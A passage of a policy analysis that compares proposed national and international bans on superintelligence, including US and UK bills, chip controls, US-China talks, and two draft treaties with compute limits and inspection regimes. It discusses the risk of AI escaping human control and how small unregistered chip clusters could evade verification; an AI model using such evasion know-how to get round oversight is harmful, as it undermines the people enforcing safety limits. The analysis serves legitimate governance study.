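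None of these figures shows how long China would take to get past the point where the Americans stopped. Some Chinese progress may come from copying. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. A Chinese company with nobody to copy would probably slow down, but it might speed up once AI did much of its research, as METR thinks Anthropic has.

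Suppose an American superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a foreign one built with less care would have a 25% chance, and an international agreement would cut the risk to 5%. If there would otherwise be no chance of an agreement, an American ban alone would reduce the risk only if it had more than a 25% chance of leading to one, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%. If an agreement already had a 10% chance, the ban would have to raise that to about 33%.

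The numbers are invented, and changing them could change the result. If Chinese developers would be as careful as American ones, almost any improvement in the chance of an agreement would justify the ban on safety grounds. Opponents could reply that a country that has already stopped has less to offer in negotiations, though it could still offer not to start again.

The companies would find it hard to move abroad because they would need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the American government already controls exports of the best chips. On 20 November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wants to keep the industry at home, but a later government could use the same power to stop companies from escaping a ban.

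### If Britain bans it

Britain has one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent company. Section 38 of ControlAI's draft covers work only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A researcher in London who designed a training run for a data centre in Iowa might therefore commit an offence. She could lawfully do the same work in California, and Google would probably move her whole team there.

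A lone British ban would therefore delay superintelligence very little. For the same reason, it would hardly increase the danger from less careful developers, so even a small chance of helping to bring about an agreement could justify it on safety grounds. But Britain would lose jobs, tax revenue and some of the expertise that its AI Security Institute relies on. The rules on precursors could do much more economic harm than the ban on superintelligence, because they would affect ordinary software companies whose foreign competitors had no such limits.

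### Banning first and negotiating afterwards

In his RUSI commentary, Browne calls for Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Section 32 of the British draft would make the second step a legal duty. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban that includes inspections, lets countries join later, and contains measures to induce them to do so. They would also have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and publish their negotiating objectives. But a government could comply even if the meetings achieved nothing.

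The American bill also has a foreign policy clause, but its ban would bind American companies before any other country agreed to one, which is presumably why Marcus calls it "unilateral".

There is some precedent for acting first. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, nine years before countries agreed the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers then had a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. However, the United States was a very large producer of CFCs, so the precedent supports an American ban on AGI more than a British one. Countries also didn't expect CFCs to give them a military advantage, as they may with AGI.

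### Control of the chips

The United States could also try to slow AI development in other countries while a ban held back its own companies. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is the second-tier H200, and on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted their access to better chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

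Such controls can delay development abroad but probably can't stop it permanently. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. Trump similarly warned that if America did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". A domestic ban might weaken the controls, because Nvidia would lose some of its American sales and lobby harder for permission to replace them abroad.

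### Does any state gain?

Browne argues that it is in no state's interest to build a technology that nobody can control. A government that was certain of this would stop building it even if its rivals continued.

Few governments are that certain. Suppose one thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of being uncontrollable and a 20% chance of being a decisive weapon. It may want nobody to build the system, but still want to build one itself if it thinks a rival is doing so. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each side would stop if it could be sure the other had. Inspections can solve that problem, but they can't help much if leaders expect the system to obey them, because each side would then prefer to build it even if the other stopped.

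Xi said in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Trump seems closer to the second position. He said China wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

### The appeal to the United Nations and the talks with China

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for help. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*. Amodei called for an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents. These measures would make a ban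 easier to enforce, but neither man is reported to have asked for one.

Britain and France supported international rules. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation but also urged countries to promote open-source models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

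America and China have since made some progress. At their September summit, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

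Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Nothing announced so far would stop either country from training any model. An incident channel could still be a useful start. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but took until 1972 to agree to limit their long-range missiles. AI negotiators may have less time. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

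### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for an agreement between America and China. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit others and would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

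Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability. The draft largely avoids the problem with a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The limits on a new model depend on its training compute:

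- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body sees the code and data, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

People could go on running existing models of any size, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. This would restrict hospitals much less than the American pause would. For example, fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens of patients' notes would take about 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 10^8 ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so a hospital could do it without asking permission.

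The draft also allows exemptions for important purposes. The technical body could permit training even above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else its director considered safe, unless America or China objected. Safety is the only criterion, so the test is much looser than the one for CFCs. It also works only if the director can tell which large models are safe, and Scher and colleagues say nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

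**Chips.** Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site and register it. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies could keep ownership of their hardware. The drafters chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

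To verify compliance, inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a declared job to check that the owner had described it honestly. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could let a data centre serve customers but not train large models. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

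The draft goes much further on research than most proposals because its drafters expect better methods to make any fixed limit ineffective. They cite a threefold fall each year in the computation needed for the same result. At that rate, work that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP two years later, which an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could perform in about 80 days.

The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision. The rest would be banned, and members could not fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies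 have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that did not join. Those countries could still rent chips under supervision in member countries. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which helped persuade them to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could begin with diplomacy and sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project.

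### The 2023 treaty

Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 has the same main limit but leaves much more for later negotiation.

| | Miotti's treaty | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models |
| Training regulated | Above 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^22 |
| Existing models above the limit | Forbidden | People may run them |
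| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Every cluster above 16 H100s goes to a declared site |
| Research methods | No specific limits | Some research forbidden |
| Enforcement | An agency that members would negotiate later | A technical body under America and China |

The biggest practical difference between the two proposals is how they treat existing models. Miotti's treaty would require members to ban possessing or using systems above the limit, so GPT-4 would have been illegal when he wrote it. Anyone who had since downloaded the largest Llama 3.1 model would have to delete it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop people from using models already released, and would limit only further training.

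Miotti's treaty also counts only 32-bit operations, although developers do most of their training with shorter, less precise numbers. Read literally, it could leave out nearly all the compute in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

As its one safeguard against small but capable systems, Miotti's treaty forbids AGI and superintelligence by name, regardless of how much compute was used to build them. It would also set up a hotline between leaders and an annual conference in Geneva to review the limits. But members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where America, China and three other countries can each veto action against themselves.

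### Objections to both drafts

The first problem is that the political will for an agreement does not exist, as Scher and colleagues concede of their own proposal. The American government has become no more supportive of the idea since they wrote. In Shenzhen, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work well. Both drafts use compute as the main limit but let members revise the number, and the later one also restricts research to slow the change in that relationship. Restricting research makes the agreement much more intrusive, though, and a ban on teaching and publishing would probably fail in an American court.

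Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Their agreement would give up some useful AI and America's technological lead, might expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and could help governments oppress people. They reply that superintelligence could concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who considers the danger remote has much less reason to accept decades of tracking researchers' jobs.

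Smaller countries would have a different complaint, because the 2025 draft would let America and China decide the limits and exemptions, and let each veto a change that hurt its own industry. Britain, for example, would have to accept rules it could not block. Two members can act faster than 190, but they can also agree on exemptions that suit them both.

Enforcement could also start a war. Scher and colleagues write that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, a claim that could be used to justify bombing a data centre. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power and the intelligence reports were wrong, the attack could cause the kind of disaster the agreement is meant to prevent. Their proposed agreement includes a process for settling disputes first, but a government that expected a breakthrough within days might not wait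 for it.

### A ban that waits for other countries

A legislature could avoid much of the competition objection by passing a ban that took effect only when named countries had passed equivalent laws. The British draft would instead come into force three months after becoming law, whatever other countries did.

Treaties often use such conditions. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect in 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needed ratification by all 44 countries it named. Several never ratified it, including the United States and China, so it has never come into force.

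An AI law should therefore name very few countries, because each country it names gains the power to block the ban. A British law could name America and China, and an American law could name only China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That would give the two governments some time to bring in other countries.

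A conditional law would not protect anyone until it took effect, and companies might hurry to finish their largest models before then. Each legislature could also wait for the other to go first, although passing a conditional law is a fairly easy way to show willingness because it restricts nothing until the other side acts.

Someone would also have to decide whether a foreign law was equivalent. China could copy the American statute word for word and then exempt its army, or not enforce it. The condition should therefore require working inspections as well as similar wording. An independent body could report on whether the other country had met the condition, and the legislature could then vote by a fixed deadline.

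The law would need a rule for what happens if another country leaves the agreement. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, which is about the length of a large training run. A longer notice period, perhaps a year, would give the other countries time to respond. If the ban ended automatically whenever one country withdrew, a single government could restart the race for everyone.

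Some parts of the law could take effect without waiting for other countries. Chip registers, incident reports and whistleblower protections would do little harm to a country's competitive position, and foreign governments would need much of the information these measures produce before they trusted a ban. Britain could also prohibit superintelligence immediately, since hardly anyone there could build it alone. Waiting for other countries is most useful for the limits on precursors, because the companies affected could otherwise lose customers to foreign rivals.
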